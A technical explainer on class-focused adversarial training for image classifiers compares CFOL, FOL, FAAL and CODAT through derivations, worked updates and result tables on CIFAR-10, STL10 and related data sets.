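If CFOL added $\eta$ to a class's score whenever the network misclassified an image of it, frequently sampled classes would gain too much. With a sampling probability of 0.3 and an error rate of 50%, cats would gain $0.15\eta$ per draw on average. Dogs, with a probability of 0.1 and an error rate of 70%, would gain only $0.07\eta$, although the network does worse on them. CFOL would then sample cats even more often.

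Dividing by the sampling probability removes this bias. CFOL draws class $y$ with probability $p_y$ and otherwise records zero for it, so the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde L_y\right] = (1-p_y)\cdot 0 + p_y \cdot \frac{\hat L_y(\theta)}{p_y} = \hat L_y(\theta).$$

In the example, a misclassified cat now counts as $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ and a misclassified dog as 10. The expected gains are $0.5\eta$ for cats and $0.7\eta$ for dogs, proportional to their error rates. A zero for an unsampled class is a placeholder and doesn't mean the network classified that class correctly.

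### Why the distribution needs mixing

The estimate is correct on average, but it can be very noisy for rarely sampled classes. If ships had a sampling probability of 0.0001, CFOL would record zero for them in nearly every step, and 10,000 when it sampled a ship that the network misclassified. With a step size of 0.01, that one mistake would raise the class's score by 100. Because the scores are exponentiated, ships would take up almost the whole distribution after that step. Until a misclassified ship was sampled, the network could get worse at recognising ships without any effect on their score.

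Mixing prevents both problems by setting a minimum of $\gamma/k$ on every sampling probability. With ten classes and $\gamma = 1/2$, the minimum is 0.05, so ships make up at least one image in twenty and no estimate exceeds 20. It also keeps every class's probability at or below 0.55, because the other nine classes have at least 0.45 between them.

MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) explains that in a related algorithm, Exp3.P, uniform exploration reduces the estimator's variance but adds regret, because the player samples from a different distribution than the one the algorithm recommends. Exp3 therefore normally needs a small $\gamma$. CFOL can use a value as large as 1/2 because its proof assumes a limit on the network's total loss over training. The uniform half of the mixture also keeps training the network on the average over classes.

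### A worked update and a wrong sign

Take ten classes, $\gamma = 1/2$ and a step size of $\eta = 0.01$. In the first step every class has a probability of 0.1. CFOL draws a cat, and the network misclassifies it under attack, so the loss is 1.

The estimate for cats is $1/0.1 = 10$, and the cat score rises from 0 to $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$. The other nine scores stay at 0. Before mixing, the new probability of cat is

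$$q_{\text{cat}} = \frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1} + 9} \approx 0.1094,$$

and mixing gives $p_{\text{cat}} = 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.1094 \approx 0.1047$. Each of the other classes falls from 0.1 to about 0.0995.

Pethick and colleagues print a minus sign in the score update, both in their statement of Hedge and in the full algorithm. With that sign, the cat score would become −0.1 and the probability of cat would fall to about 0.0957. CFOL would then train less on cats because the network had just misclassified one.

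The minus is almost certainly a mistake. It is correct in the usual form of Hedge, where the player tries to avoid losses, but CFOL's adversary tries to find them. The paper's proof treats the network's loss as the adversary's reward and defines regret as the total reward of the best fixed class minus the total reward of the learned distribution, which requires a plus. Suppose there are two classes and the network always gets the first wrong and the second right. A minus would move $q$ onto the second class, which gives no reward, while the first class would give a reward of 1 at every step. The regret would then grow almost as fast as the number of steps, contrary to the bound in the proof. The documentation of banditpylib, a software library for bandit problems, gives the reward form of Exp3 with a plus in the exponent.

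The experiments also suggest a plus sign, because Pethick and colleagues' plot of the distribution that CFOL learned on CIFAR-10 shows that it samples the hardest classes most. The paper's code listing leaves the sign unclear, because it passes a positive number ($\eta$ times 1 for a mistake) to a sampler without showing whether the sampler adds or subtracts it. Users of the official repository, *Class focused online learning (CFOL)*, can check by reporting one misclassified cat to a new sampler, which should raise the probability of cat.

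### How quickly the distribution moves

The experiments use a step size of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 5,000 times smaller than in the worked update, so one misclassified cat raises the probability of cat from 0.1 to only about 0.1000009. But the scores accumulate over training. If each image counts as one update, an epoch of 50,000 images raises a class's score by about 0.1 times its error rate. A class whose error rate is 20 points above that of the other nine therefore gains 0.02 on their scores each epoch. After 100 epochs its lead is 2, which gives it a probability of 0.45 in the learned distribution and about 0.28 after mixing.

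The step size recommended in theory is much larger, $\eta = \sqrt{\log k/(4kC)}$, where $C$ is the limit on the network's total loss. With ten million draws and an error rate of one half, $C$ would be about five million and $\eta$ about $10^{-4}$, fifty times the value in the experiments. Pethick and colleagues suggest that the limit doesn't hold for every possible sequence of classes. A small step size reduces this problem because the sampling is then only mildly adversarial at first, when the network is still inaccurate on every class.

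They tried four step sizes on CIFAR-10:

| Step size | Average robust accuracy | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 50.8% | 27.0% |
| $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 50.1% | 32.0% |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 49.6% | 30.0% |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 49.3% | 28.5% |

Average accuracy falls steadily as the step size grows. Accuracy on the weakest class shows no clear trend beyond what random variation between runs could produce, but at all four step sizes it is above the 23.5% of average training with attacks. So the method doesn't seem to depend on a precise choice of step size.

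### Weighting the gradients instead

A developer who doesn't want to change how the training data is sampled can draw classes uniformly and multiply each image's gradient by $k p_y$. For a class-balanced data set this just means leaving the data loader alone. The expected gradient is the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\nabla_\theta L_y\right] = \sum_{y=1}^{k} p_y \nabla_\theta L_y = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{unif}}\left[k\, p_y \nabla_\theta L_y\right]$$

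If cats have a probability of 0.3, CFOL trains on about 30 cats in every 100 images. The reweighted variant trains on about 10, each with a weight of 3. It samples each class with probability $1/k$, so its loss estimate for the sampled class is $k$ times that class's loss. The estimate never exceeds $k$, even for a class with a weight close to zero, so mixing is no longer needed to keep the estimates bounded. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues used the same update for known groups in 2019.

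The two variants give the same gradient only in expectation. Thirty different cats give a less noisy gradient than ten cats counted three times. A ResNet also normalises its internal activations using the mean and variance of the batch, which depend on the images in the batch but not on their weights.

On CIFAR-10, the reweighted variant had a robust accuracy of 49.6% on average and 31.0% on the weakest class, compared with 50.1% and 32.0% for sampling. Reweighting had higher clean accuracy on the weakest class, at 73.7% against 68.3%. Each figure comes from one run, so these differences aren't a strong reason to prefer either variant. Sampling is probably the better default if the attack takes up most of the training compute, since it runs more of its attacks on images that matter for the weak classes.

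### The same algorithm over single images

CFOL adapts focused online learning (FOL), which Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler proposed for minimising the maximum loss over single examples. FOL has a score for every training image and ignores the labels when it samples. It needs a unique index for each image, whereas CFOL needs only the label. FOL is otherwise similar to CFOL. It draws an image, updates the model, divides the loss by the image's sampling probability and adjusts that image's score.

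CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so FOL starts with a probability of 1/50,000 for each, and a mistake at that probability gives a loss estimate of 50,000. In 200 epochs, FOL draws a typical image about 200 times, while CFOL draws a typical class about a million times. FOL therefore has far less evidence for each probability it has to learn.

This helps to explain why FOL did so little for the weakest class in the experiments on adversarial training. Pethick and colleagues used a step size of $10^{-7}$, so one mistake adds about 0.005 to an image's score at the start. Even an image that the network misclassified on all 200 draws would end with a score of only about 1. Its probability before mixing would be 2.7 times that of an image the network always got right. A larger step size moves the distribution further but makes the results worse. At $5 \times 10^{-6}$, FOL's average robust accuracy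 fell to 42.8% and its accuracy on the weakest class fell to 15.6%. Perhaps training concentrated on images that the network could never classify correctly under attack.

### Results on four data sets

The main experiments use a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The PGD attacks are the same as before, with 7 steps in training and 20 in testing. The table shows robust accuracy, first for average training with attacks and then for CFOL. The 20% tail is the mean accuracy over the 20% of classes with the lowest accuracy, which is 2 classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100.

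| Data set | Average | 20% tail | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.4% → 50.1% | 24.0% → 33.0% | 23.5% → 32.0% |
| STL10 | 36.9% → 37.6% | 9.0% → 13.9% | 5.9% → 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.2% → 25.2% | 6.5% → 7.7% | 0% → 4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 23.5% → 20.2% | 4.5% → 7.4% | 0% → 2% |

On CIFAR-10, cats and deer rose to roughly the level of birds and dogs. The step size of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ was the best of the four in the earlier table, so 32.0% probably slightly overstates the method's performance. The mean over three runs was 30.8%. Labelled conditional value at risk (LCVaR), which computes new class weights for each batch, reached 24.4%.

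The 50.1% average combines gains in some classes with losses in others. The two weakest CIFAR-10 classes gained 9 points each, so the other eight must have lost about 3.8 points each for the average to fall by only 1.3. Whether this trade is good depends on how much the weak classes matter, but it is clearly much better than the one on CIFAR-100, where the weakest twenty classes gained 1.25 points on average and the other eighty lost about 4. On Tiny ImageNet, the weakest forty gained 2.9 points and the other 160 lost about 4.8.

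The poorer trade-off on the larger data sets has several possible reasons. When dozens of classes are very weak, each gets only a little of the extra weight. Pethick and colleagues tuned the step size on CIFAR-10 and used it unchanged on the other data sets in the table. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, which limits how much a network can learn by seeing a class more often. But STL10 also has 500 per class, and CFOL improved both its average and its weakest class, so small classes can't be the whole explanation.

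The weakest-class figures for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are too coarse to support strong conclusions. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so 4% is four images, and each Tiny ImageNet class has 50, so 2% is one. The tail figures are more informative because each averages over 2,000 test images, and they support a real but small improvement. On STL10, by contrast, the weakest class rose from 47 to 98 correct images out of 800.

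The results are better on clean images. Although CFOL trains on attacked images, its clean accuracy on the weakest CIFAR-100 class was 25%, compared with 6% for average training with attacks, and its average clean accuracy was almost the same (55.9% against 56.3%). On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy on the weakest class rose from 2% to 16%, while the average fell by 1.8 points. Extra sampling seems to teach the network to recognise these classes, even when it does little to protect them against an attack of this strength.

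CFOL also improves weak classes in other networks. With the older VGG-16, robust accuracy on the weakest CIFAR-10 class rose from 19.4% to 30.7%, while the average fell from 48.0% to 46.1%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy on the weakest class rose from 28.5% to 39.1%. Pethick and colleagues trained a larger network, a Wide ResNet-34-10, with CFOL and a mixing parameter of 0.8. It reached 32.8% on the weakest CIFAR-10 class, compared with 28.1% for the TRADES network with the same architecture. With the much smaller ResNet-18, CFOL reached 32.0%.

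### When some classes have fewer images

CFOL chooses a class and then draws an image from it, so with a uniform distribution over classes it samples a rare class as often as a common one. On an imbalanced data set, this differs from average training even before the scores change. Developers must therefore choose whether the learned distribution starts from equal probabilities or from the class frequencies in the data, and which of the two to mix into it.

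Pethick and colleagues tested three combinations on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 5,000 training images and the smallest has 500. The classes in the test set are still equal in size.

| Method | Robust average | Robust 20% tail | Robust weakest class | Clean weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training with attacks | 40.7% | 22.0% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| CFOL, starts equal, mixes equal | 39.9% | 25.5% | 22.2% | 67.3% |
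| CFOL, starts at frequencies, mixes equal | 41.0% | 26.3% | 22.4% | 63.6% |
| CFOL, starts at frequencies, mixes frequencies | 39.9% | 26.3% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

CFOL improves robust accuracy on the weakest class by 4.5 points for the last combination and by no more than 1 point for the other two. Weakest-class accuracy varies by several points between runs, so these gains are weak evidence that CFOL helps the weakest class. The tail improves by about 4 points in all three cases, which is stronger evidence of a benefit.

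Surprisingly, sampling classes at their frequencies in the data gives the highest robust accuracy on the weakest class, even though it gives rare classes the least weight. It also gives the smallest improvement on clean images. Overfitting may explain this, because equal sampling draws each image of the smallest class ten times as often as each image of the largest, and adversarially trained networks tend to memorise their training images. If overfitting is the cause, equal sampling is the better choice for clean accuracy but a doubtful one for robustness, though repeated runs would be needed to confirm this.

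### Fixed weights from a first run

A fixed distribution is simpler than a learned one, so a natural baseline is to train once to choose the distribution and again to use it. Pethick and colleagues first ran average training with attacks and measured the robust accuracy $a_y$ of each class. They then set $q_y$ in proportion to $e^{-a_y}$, mixed it with the uniform distribution and trained a new network with these probabilities held fixed.

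This did not help the weakest class. Its robust accuracy fell from 23.5% after the first run to 21.8% with a mixing parameter of 0.5 and 23.3% with 0.9. Tail accuracy rose from 24.0% to 27.6% and 25.3%, respectively. The baseline had used accuracies from the test set, which should have given it an advantage.

But the fixed weights were hardly different from equal ones. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so $e^{-a_y}$ varies little. A class with 23.5% accuracy gets a factor of 0.79, and a class with 74% gets 0.48. After mixing with $\gamma = 0.5$, the weakest class has a probability of about 0.115 instead of 0.1, whereas CFOL can raise a class's probability to 0.55. The experiment therefore shows that a slight fixed reweighting isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether a stronger one would work.

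A fairer test would fix the weights at the average of the distribution CFOL learned. If that performed as well as CFOL, the benefit would come from finding good weights, and later runs could reuse them without the adversary. If it performed worse, changing the weights during training would be part of the benefit.

### What to watch in the learned distribution

The sampling distribution is worth recording during training alongside each class's error on attacked training images and attacked held-out images. Without those errors, a high probability could mean either that CFOL is successfully concentrating on a weak class or that it is wasting images on a class that can't improve.

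With ten classes and $\gamma = 1/2$, a class whose sampling probability stays close to 0.55 has reached the maximum weight CFOL can give it. There is no reason to intervene while its training error is still falling. Once the error stops falling, more than half of the sampled training images come from a class that no longer benefits, possibly because it overlaps with another class or contains wrong labels. A larger $\gamma$ limits the damage to the other classes. A network can also memorise the training images of a weak class, so that its training error falls and CFOL shifts weight to other classes. The class is then still weak on new images, which only the held-out error reveals.

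Similar classes can also alternate as the worst class. More weight on cats leads the network to label more dogs as cats, so the error on dogs rises and the weight moves to dogs. The scores make this worse because they add up all past losses. Suppose the score for cats is 2 higher than the score for dogs, as in the earlier calculation, and the error rate on cats then falls to 10 points below that on dogs. At a step size of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, the gap between the scores shrinks by only 0.01 per epoch and would take 200 epochs to close, so cats would keep their extra weight for the rest of training. A step size of $10^{-5}$ closes the same gap in 40 epochs, but new gaps also grow five times as fast, so the distribution is more likely to overshoot. If the distribution swings back and forth while the held-out errors of the two classes move in opposite directions, a smaller step size or a larger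 $\gamma$ should help.

Pethick and colleagues plot the validation accuracy of each CIFAR-10 class over training, and under both CFOL and FOL several classes rise and fall instead of improving steadily. The accuracy of class 0 (airplane, in the usual numbering) drops when the learning rate is cut at epoch 100, which they call curious but don't explain. A likely reason is that the network changes quickly after a cut, while the class distribution still reflects the errors of the previous hundred epochs. An easy class such as airplane would then have a low weight just as the network settles into a new solution, and its score would rise too slowly to correct this. Checking the accuracy of every class just before and after each cut shows whether a strong class has become weak.

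## Finding the worst class distribution in each batch

CFOL changes its class distribution slowly, so its weights partly reflect errors from many epochs ago. FAAL and class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT) compute a new distribution for each batch, without keeping scores from earlier ones. After attacking the batch's images, they compute each class's average loss, find the class distribution that maximizes the weighted loss, and use it for a single update. The weights are always up to date, but on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 they depend on only about 13 images per class.

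### Why the adversary stays near uniform

If the adversary could choose any class distribution, it would put all its weight on the class with the highest loss in the batch. The network would then learn from only about 13 of the batch's 128 images. That class might also have the highest loss only by chance. Suppose the network's true error rate on attacked images is 50% in every class. With 13 images per class, each observed error rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the highest of the ten will typically be above 70%.

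Zhang and colleagues give another reason to restrict the adversary. They cite a 2018 result by Weihua Hu and colleagues that distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is too pessimistic when applied directly and often does no better than training on the average loss. They also cite Sagawa and colleagues' finding that large networks need strong regularisation before DRO improves their performance on the worst group. Zhi and colleagues add that putting all the weight on one class can make training unstable.

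The usual remedy is to restrict the adversary to an uncertainty set of distributions close to uniform. This also limits the damage from a class that is hard because of wrong labels or overlap with another class.

### Four uncertainty sets

Take three classes with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5, and an unrestricted adversary would reach 0.9.

A floor gives every class a weight of at least $\gamma/k$. The adversary assigns each class this minimum and adds the remaining $1-\gamma$ to the worst class, so the weighted loss is $\gamma$ times the average plus $1-\gamma$ times the maximum. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the weights are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the loss is 0.70. CFOL's mixing imposes this kind of floor, and the resulting objective is the mixture of worst and average risk that Abernethy and colleagues suggest.

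A cap limits every weight to at most $c$. The adversary fills the worst class up to the cap, then the next worst, until the weights sum to one. A cap of 0.5 gives weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and a loss of 0.65. This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $k$ equally likely classes, the cap is $1/(\alpha k)$, so a cap of 0.5 on three classes means $\alpha = 2/3$, or the average of the worst two. CVaR also has a form without any weights:

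$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha k}\sum_{y=1}^{k} \max(L_y - t,\, 0) \right\}$$

In the example the minimum is at $t = 0.4$, where the formula gives $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$.

Xu and colleagues apply CVaR to classes and call the result label CVaR (LCVaR). They designed it for imbalanced data, so each class's cap is proportional to its frequency. A second version lets $\alpha$ differ between classes, which could help a developer who trusts the labels of some classes more than others.

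A floor on the class weights also caps them. With ten classes and $\gamma = 1/2$, CFOL's floor of 0.05 keeps every weight at or below 0.55. The cap alone doesn't guarantee the floor, since it would allow weights of 0.55 on cats, 0.45 on deer and zero on the other eight classes. Pethick and colleagues link CFOL to CVaR because of this cap, but CFOL allows a smaller set of distributions than CVaR with the same cap.

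A chi-squared ball limits the squared distance from the uniform distribution:

$$\sum_{y=1}^{k} \frac{(q_y - 1/k)^2}{1/k} \le \rho$$

If no weight would become negative, the best distribution moves each weight in proportion to how far its class's loss is from the average. Writing $\bar L$ for the average and $V$ for the variance of the class losses, the solution and its value are

$$q_y = \frac{1}{k}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{V}}\,(L_y - \bar L)\right), \qquad \sum_{y=1}^{k} q_y L_y = \bar L + \sqrt{\rho V}.$$

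The variance in the example is 0.0867. A radius of $\rho = 0.25$ gives weights of about 0.16, 0.28 and 0.56 and a loss of $0.5 + \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.0867} \approx 0.647$.

The ball contains every class distribution once $\rho$ reaches $k-1$, which is 2 for three classes and 9 for ten. MIT's *Lecture Notes 14* (2024) use a chi-squared ball in this way to protect groups whose membership is unknown. Their radius is $(1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share. For ten equal groups it would be 81, far more than the 9 needed.

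A Kullback–Leibler ball is defined by the divergence between class distributions, the same divergence that TRADES applies to output probabilities. Developers can compare sets without writing every solver themselves by using the open-source Python library that Liu, Wang and colleagues present in *DRO*. It includes 14 formulations and works with PyTorch.

### The two Kullback–Leibler solutions

The divergence is not symmetric, so there are two possible balls around the uniform distribution $u$:

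$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u) = \sum_{y=1}^{k} q_y \log(k q_y) \le \tau \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{y=1}^{k} \log(k q_y) \le \tau$$

Lagrange multipliers solve both problems. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier for the divergence and $\mu$ the multiplier for the requirement that the weights sum to one. For $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u)$, setting the derivative with respect to $q_y$ to zero gives

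$$L_y - \lambda\left(\log(k q_y) + 1\right) - \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_y = \frac{e^{L_y/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{L_j/\lambda}}.$$

A smaller $\lambda$ moves more weight to the worst class, and the solver lowers $\lambda$ until the divergence reaches $\tau$. The class weights are Hedge's exponential weights, computed from the losses in one batch instead of the accumulated scores.

For $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)$, the same step gives

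$$L_y + \frac{\lambda}{k q_y} - \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_y = \frac{\lambda}{k(\mu - L_y)},$$

where $\mu$ is larger than every class loss. The solver lowers $\mu$ towards the largest loss until the divergence reaches $\tau$, and $\lambda$ follows from the weights summing to one. No weight can reach zero, because the divergence would then be infinite.

For small changes, either divergence is about half the chi-squared distance, so $\tau = 0.125$ is comparable to $\rho = 0.25$. The two directions then give almost the same answer:

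| Uncertainty set | Weights for losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution only | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.500 |
| Floor of 1/6 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.700 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.650 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho = 0.25$ | 0.16, 0.28, 0.56 | 0.647 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,u)$, $\tau = 0.125$ | 0.18, 0.25, 0.57 | 0.650 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\Vert\,q)$, $\tau = 0.125$ | 0.19, 0.23, 0.58 | 0.651 |
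| All distributions | 0, 0, 1 | 0.900 |

The direction of the KL divergence matters more for larger balls. At $\tau = 0.5$, FAAL's setting for CIFAR-10, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u)$ gives weights of 0.06, 0.13 and 0.81, while $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)$ gives 0.09, 0.12 and 0.79.

Zhang and colleagues write the uniform distribution first in FAAL's constraint, which usually means $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)$, and the lemma behind their generalisation theorem uses the same order. Their implementation solves the problem with cvxpy, a general convex solver, where it is easy to swap the arguments by accident. Users can check the order by passing the three losses and $\tau = 0.5$ to `solve_kl_dro`. A first weight of 0.09 means the code matches the paper, and 0.06 means it uses the other direction.

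### FAAL's three phases

FAAL's first phase, the PGD attack, maximises cross-entropy. The second phase solves for the class weights using each class's average margin on the attacked images. The third updates the network on cross-entropy, with each image given its class's weight.

FAAL computes the margin from probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. In a class of 13 images, a single image with a cross-entropy of 10 adds about 0.77 to the class average, but changing one image's margin can move the average by at most about 0.15. The margin also identifies the worse class correctly in the earlier two-class example, where cross-entropy does not. A higher margin is worse, and the average is 0.10 for the class with 0% accuracy and about −0.8 for the class with 90% accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with each loss in the second phase,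 using the margin improved the weak classes more.

FAAL's three phases don't optimise a single function. Under Danskin's theorem, which MIT researchers used to justify ordinary adversarial training, the gradient of an inner maximum equals the gradient with the maximising choice held fixed. If FAAL used cross-entropy throughout and the attack were perfect, holding the class weights fixed during the update would give an exact gradient of the worst-case loss. But FAAL's weights maximise the margin while its update lowers cross-entropy, so the step isn't the gradient of either worst-case objective. FAAL may still work, but only experiments can show whether it does.

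### Two epochs of fine-tuning

The most useful experiments start from networks that already have good average robustness. Zhang and colleagues took four adversarially trained Wide ResNet-34-10 networks and fine-tuned each on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, with $\tau = 0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.01, then 0.001. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training. The table gives average accuracy and then accuracy on the weakest class, both under AutoAttack:

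| Original training | Before | After FAAL | After FAAL with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.5% / 24.4% | 50.8% / 35.7% | 52.5% / 36.9% |
| TRADES | 52.5% / 23.2% | 50.9% / 35.3% | 52.5% / 35.4% |
| MART | 51.0% / 22.0% | 48.6% / 34.0% | 50.3% / 36.4% |
| TRADES with AWP | 56.2% / 25.8% | 49.9% / 30.6% | 53.9% / 37.0% |

MART is a form of adversarial training that puts more emphasis on misclassified images. For the PGD-trained network, two epochs raised the weakest class by 11.3 points, which is more than test-set noise can explain. The average fell by only 1.7 points, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

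The extra training probably isn't the cause either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a TRADES network with values of $\tau$ from 0, which weights the classes equally, to 1. As $\tau$ rose, robust accuracy on the weakest class tended to rise and the average tended to fall. Fine-tuning the PGD-trained network for four, six or eight epochs gave 34.0% to 35.8% on the weakest class, which was no real improvement over two epochs.

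In the last row of the table, a network trained with AWP lost 6.3 points on average when FAAL fine-tuned it without AWP. The loss was only 2.3 points when fine-tuning kept AWP, so much of the larger loss seems to come from dropping AWP rather than from the class weights.

FAAL also did better than fair robust learning (FRL), which uses held-out data to set its weights. Two versions of FRL reached 33.1% and 31.7% on the weakest class of the PGD-trained network after 80 epochs. On a smaller ResNet-18, FAAL was only slightly better, at 31.1% compared with 30.7% for the better version of FRL, but it was still much faster.

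The comparison with two other methods is less fair. After two epochs, worst-class adversarial training (WAT) had a weakest-class accuracy of 25.2%, and class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA) had 24.7%. Both methods adjust their class settings only once per epoch, so two epochs left almost no time for those adjustments to take effect, and neither method was designed for fine-tuning.

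### Training from scratch and weight averaging

Zhang and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 epochs. They weighted the classes equally for the first 100 epochs, then used $\tau = 0.25$ until epoch 150 and $\tau = 0.5$ after that.

| Method | Clean average | Clean weakest class | AutoAttack average | AutoAttack weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.7% | 55.8% | 47.4% | 12.9% |
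| TRADES | 82.5% | 66.1% | 49.1% | 20.7% |
| CFA | 80.8% | 64.6% | 50.1% | 24.4% |
| CFA with TRADES | 80.4% | 66.2% | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| WAT with TRADES | 80.4% | 66.0% | 46.2% | 30.7% |
| FAAL | 82.2% | 62.9% | 49.1% | 33.7% |
| FAAL with TRADES | 81.6% | 68.9% | 48.5% | 33.6% |

FAAL has the highest robust accuracy on the weakest class, but weight averaging also helped. From epoch 100, Zhang and colleagues kept an exponential moving average of the network's parameters, which tends to make results more stable. They note that CFA also averages its weights, but mention no averaging for PGD training, TRADES or WAT.

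The averages in the table suggest that this matters. FAAL's average robust accuracy is 1.7 points higher than PGD training's, but reweighting lowered the average by about the same amount in most of the fine-tuning experiments. Something other than reweighting must have raised it, and weight averaging is the most likely cause. The PGD baseline also looks weak. Zhi and colleagues trained a similar network for only 100 epochs and got 18.8% on the weakest class, so the baseline's longer run may have overfitted.

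FAAL's comparison with CFA is probably sound, because both methods used weight averaging and FAAL is ahead by 7 to 9 points. Its 3-point lead over WAT is uncertain, because it could be explained by weight averaging or by the random variation between training runs that Pethick and colleagues measured. A fair test would average the weights in every method and repeat each run with several seeds.

On CIFAR-100, FAAL used a much smaller ball, with $\tau = 0.05$. When trained from scratch, it reached 3% on the weakest class, the same as WAT and one more correct test image than CFA.

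FAAL takes about as long to train as comparable methods. On one RTX 3090 Ti, a CIFAR-10 epoch took 2.69 minutes with FAAL, compared with 2.63 for TRADES, 2.75 for CFA and 2.88 for WAT. If the solver accounts for the whole difference from TRADES, it takes about 9 milliseconds per batch.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and compression, which they regard as a test of protection against unknown shifts. FAAL with TRADES raised accuracy on the weakest class from 57.3% to 62.4% under Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 60.3% to 52.3% under motion blur and from 65.2% to 60.5% under zoom blur. They suggest that the small ball doesn't cover such shifts. A larger ball wouldn't necessarily help, because class weights represent changes in the mix of classes, while blur changes the images within each class.

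### CODAT's single objective

CODAT, which Zhi and colleagues published in 2025, uses the chi-squared ball. Because its worst-case loss has a closed form, no solver is needed. Each step attacks the batch, averages the cross-entropy within each class, and takes a gradient step on

$$\bar L + \sqrt{\rho V}.$$

CODAT's training loss is therefore the average loss plus a penalty for differences between classes. The radius $\rho$, which Zhi and colleagues call $\eta$, sets the size of the penalty. They use 0.3 for ResNet-18 and 0.8 for Wide ResNet-34-10.

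Differentiating the single objective with respect to $L_y$ gives exactly the weight $q_y$ from the closed form. Computing the weights, holding them fixed and taking a weighted step would therefore produce the same update, as Danskin's theorem implies. This undercuts the CODAT paper's argument that a single objective is better than computing weights and then updating the network because separate steps might conflict. CODAT does differ from FAAL in using the same loss throughout, and from CFOL and WAT in computing its weights from the current batch.

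CODAT's adversary is also more restricted than those in CFOL and FAAL. With ten classes, it can give a single class a weight of at most 0.26 for $\rho = 0.3$ and 0.37 for $\rho = 0.8$. The maximum is 0.55 in CFOL. In FAAL with $\tau = 0.5$, it is about 0.50 or 0.57, depending on the direction of the divergence.

### When the closed form gives negative weights

The proof of the closed form includes the constraint that weights can't be negative but never enforces it. The formula therefore gives a negative weight to any class whose loss is more than $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ standard deviations below the average. This threshold is about 1.83 standard deviations for $\rho = 0.3$ and 1.12 for $\rho = 0.8$. With ten classes, negative weights are impossible only if the radius $\rho$ is 1/9 or less.

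Negative weights should be common at $\rho = 0.8$. If ten class losses are evenly spaced, the two lowest are 1.57 and 1.22 standard deviations below the average. Both have negative weights at $\rho = 0.8$, but neither does at $\rho = 0.3$.

A negative weight rewards the network for getting worse at a class. In the three-class example with $\rho = 1.5$, if the loss on the best class rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the others stay the same, CODAT's objective falls from about 0.861 to about 0.855. The worst-class objective was supposed to avoid this levelling down. The attack also no longer matches the objective for that class. At $\rho = 2$, the formula gives 0.916, which is impossible for a weighted average of losses no greater than 0.9.

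*Re-weighting based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) deliberately allows negative weights in a chi-squared ball to make accuracy similar across groups. Negative weights are undesirable when training for the worst class, and developers can avoid them by setting them to zero and solving again for the remaining classes. With $\rho = 1.5$, this gives weights of 0, 0.09 and 0.91 and a correct worst-case loss of 0.854.

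As Zhi and colleagues increased the radius from 0.1 to 2.0, average robust accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy on the weakest class first rose and then fell. They attribute the later fall to an overly conservative model. Negative weights may also explain it, since three of the ten classes would have them at $\rho = 2$ if the losses were evenly spaced.

### CODAT's results

Zhi and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs with ten-step PGD attacks. The results below are average and weakest-class accuracy under AutoAttack, with a ResNet-18 unless stated otherwise. SVHN is a set of photographs of house-number digits.

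| Data set | PGD training | CFOL | WAT | CODAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% / 18.8% | 43.0% / 22.1% | 46.8% / 30.9% | 46.6% / 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 47.5% / 22.3% | 48.2% / 27.8% | 50.1% / 30.3% | 50.2% / 33.4% |
| SVHN | 47.3% / 31.9% | 37.0% / 27.6% | 47.0% / 33.3% | 46.3% / 38.6% |
| STL10 | 33.9% / 5.8% | 23.0% / 6.1% | 29.7% / 11.6% | 29.5% / 13.3% |

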